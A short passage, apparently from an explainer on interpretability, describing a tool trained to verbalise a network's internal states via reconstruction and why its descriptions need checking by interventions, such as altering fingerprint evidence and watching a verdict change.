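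These tools are more useful at the start of the procedure than at the end. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained theirs to produce descriptions from which a second network could reconstruct the original state. This training did not directly reward true descriptions, so they checked the tool's findings by other methods. A researcher could use a description that mentions alarm at the fingerprint report to choose which state to test, but she would still have to change the evidence, discredit it, and see what happened to the verdict.
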